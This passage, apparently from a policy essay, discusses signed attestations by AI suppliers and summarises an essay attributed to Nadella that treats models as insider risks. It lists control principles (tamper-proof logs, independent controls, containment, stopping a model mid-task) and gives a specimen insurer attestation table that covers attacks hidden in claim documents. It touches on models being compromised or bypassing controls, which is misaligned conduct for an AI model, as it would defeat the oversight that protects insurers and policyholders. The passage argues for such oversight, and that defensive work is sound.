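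Lawyers will prefer vague wording, and the SolarWinds ruling gives them a reason to. A legislature can make vague wording harder to use by writing the text of the attestation itself, with blanks for numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers. "We protect model weights with industry-leading controls" would become "Fourteen people can copy the weights. An outside team last tried to steal them in May, and failed."

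The hardest objection to answer is that customers may stop checking the system once they have a signed statement. An insurer's staff might approve whatever an AI assistant recommends because its supplier has attested to a low error rate. No wording in the attestation can prevent this, so the customer has to remain answerable for how it uses the system.

### Nadella's rules for buyers

In Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay from 10 October, Microsoft's chief executive takes this position. Nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, he writes, yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. "A model provider's assurances do not relieve us of that responsibility." Companies should treat models as they treat powerful employees, who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's control.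 Nadella sets out seven principles:

- **Model diversity:** no important outcome depends on a single model, and no model verifies its own work.
- **Observation:** every meaningful action leaves a tamper-proof record that people can read.
- **Verifiability:** the company continually tests the whole system, including failures, attacks and changes.
- **Independent controls:** the company decides for itself what a model can access and do.
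- **Independent audit:** no model controls both the system's behaviour and the evidence used to judge it.
- **Containment:** the company assumes from the start that an attacker has compromised the model, and an authorised person can stop it in the middle of a task.
- **Incident disclosure:** the people affected hear about a failure promptly, and the industry learns which controls failed.

Nadella wants models to show their reasoning but doesn't regard it as dependable evidence. He also warns that using one model to watch another may leave a company with "nested black boxes". The controls therefore have to be outside the model, where it can't bypass them.

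This is sound engineering advice. It also serves Microsoft's interests, since Microsoft would rather its customers accept responsibility than sue. But responsibility to the public is separate from liability between companies. An insurer should answer to a policyholder whose claim it wrongly refused, even if an AI assistant recommended the refusal. The insurer should then be able to recover its loss from the assistant's supplier if the supplier's statement about the assistant was false.

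Buyers also can't follow all seven principles alone. An insurer can limit the assistant's permissions, keep a way to stop it and test it on old claims. But if the assistant runs on a host's computers, the insurer needs the host to keep the records and disclose incidents. The more a buyer depends on its suppliers for evidence, the more it needs them to attest to it.

### A specimen attestation for an insurer

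Suppose an insurer uses an assistant to read home-insurance claims, compare them with the policy and recommend payment or refusal. An integrator built the assistant on a developer's model, and a cloud company hosts it. The insurer's staff make the final decisions. The figures below are illustrative, and the firm named in each row signs that row.

| Statement | Evidence | Checker | Renewal trigger | Remedy |
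|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Host:** the service runs the listed model version, system prompt and filters | Remote attestation, or deployment records if the host doesn't offer it | Auditor, plus the insurer's weekly test for changes | Any change to a listed item | The insurer may return to the old version for 90 days, or leave without charge |
| **Integrator:** the assistant wrongly recommended refusal in 6 of 3,000 test claims, so the rate is at most 0.4% with 95% confidence | Test claims that experienced claims handlers have judged | Independent tester, with a sample rechecked by the insurer | A new version, a new type of policy, or 6 wrong refusals in a monthly sample of 500 | The integrator pays for staff to review past refusals |
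| **Integrator:** we tested listed attacks hidden in claim documents, and disclosed those we can't stop | Success rates, with the number of attempts | Outside attack team | A new version or a serious new attack | Immediate shutdown of attachment reading, and a refund until the integrator fixes the fault |
| **Integrator:** the assistant can read claim files and draft letters, but can't send payments | Permission settings and action logs | The insurer | A new tool or permission | The integrator repays any unauthorised payment |
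| **Developer and host:** we don't use claims, or staff's corrections, for training or our own business decisions | Records of data flows and training data | Auditor with confidential access | New terms or a new subcontractor | A fixed sum, and deletion of any model trained on the data |
| **Host:** we delete prompts and answers within 30 days unless a legal order prevents it | Records of destroyed encryption keys | Auditor, using marked test claims | A legal order or a change to storage | A fixed sum, plus the cost of any resulting leak |
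| **All three:** we have disclosed every known incident that affected this service or its data in the past year, and will report new ones within 72 hours | Incident registers | Auditor, who compares the registers with internal logs | Every new incident | The insurer may leave, and no liability cap applies to an incident that a firm concealed |

If the true rate of wrong refusals were 0.4%, a monthly sample of 500 would contain two on average, and six or more only about 2% of the time. Finding six is therefore good evidence that the assistant has become worse than the statement allows, or that real claims differ from the test claims. The two sums are fixed in advance because the insurer could rarely prove how much a breach of those promises had cost it.

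Suppose the host installs a new model version on 3 August without telling anyone, and the insurer's weekly test raises an alarm on 7 August. The insurer sends the result to the host, whose deployment records confirm the change. The integrator's two test statements lapse because they covered the old version. The insurer can return to that version while the integrator repeats its tests. The insurer's staff recheck every refusal the assistant has recommended since 3 August. If the insurer handles 500 claims a day, even a 0.4% error rate would mean two wrong recommendations a day, so its staff should have been reading the refusals closely before the alarm.
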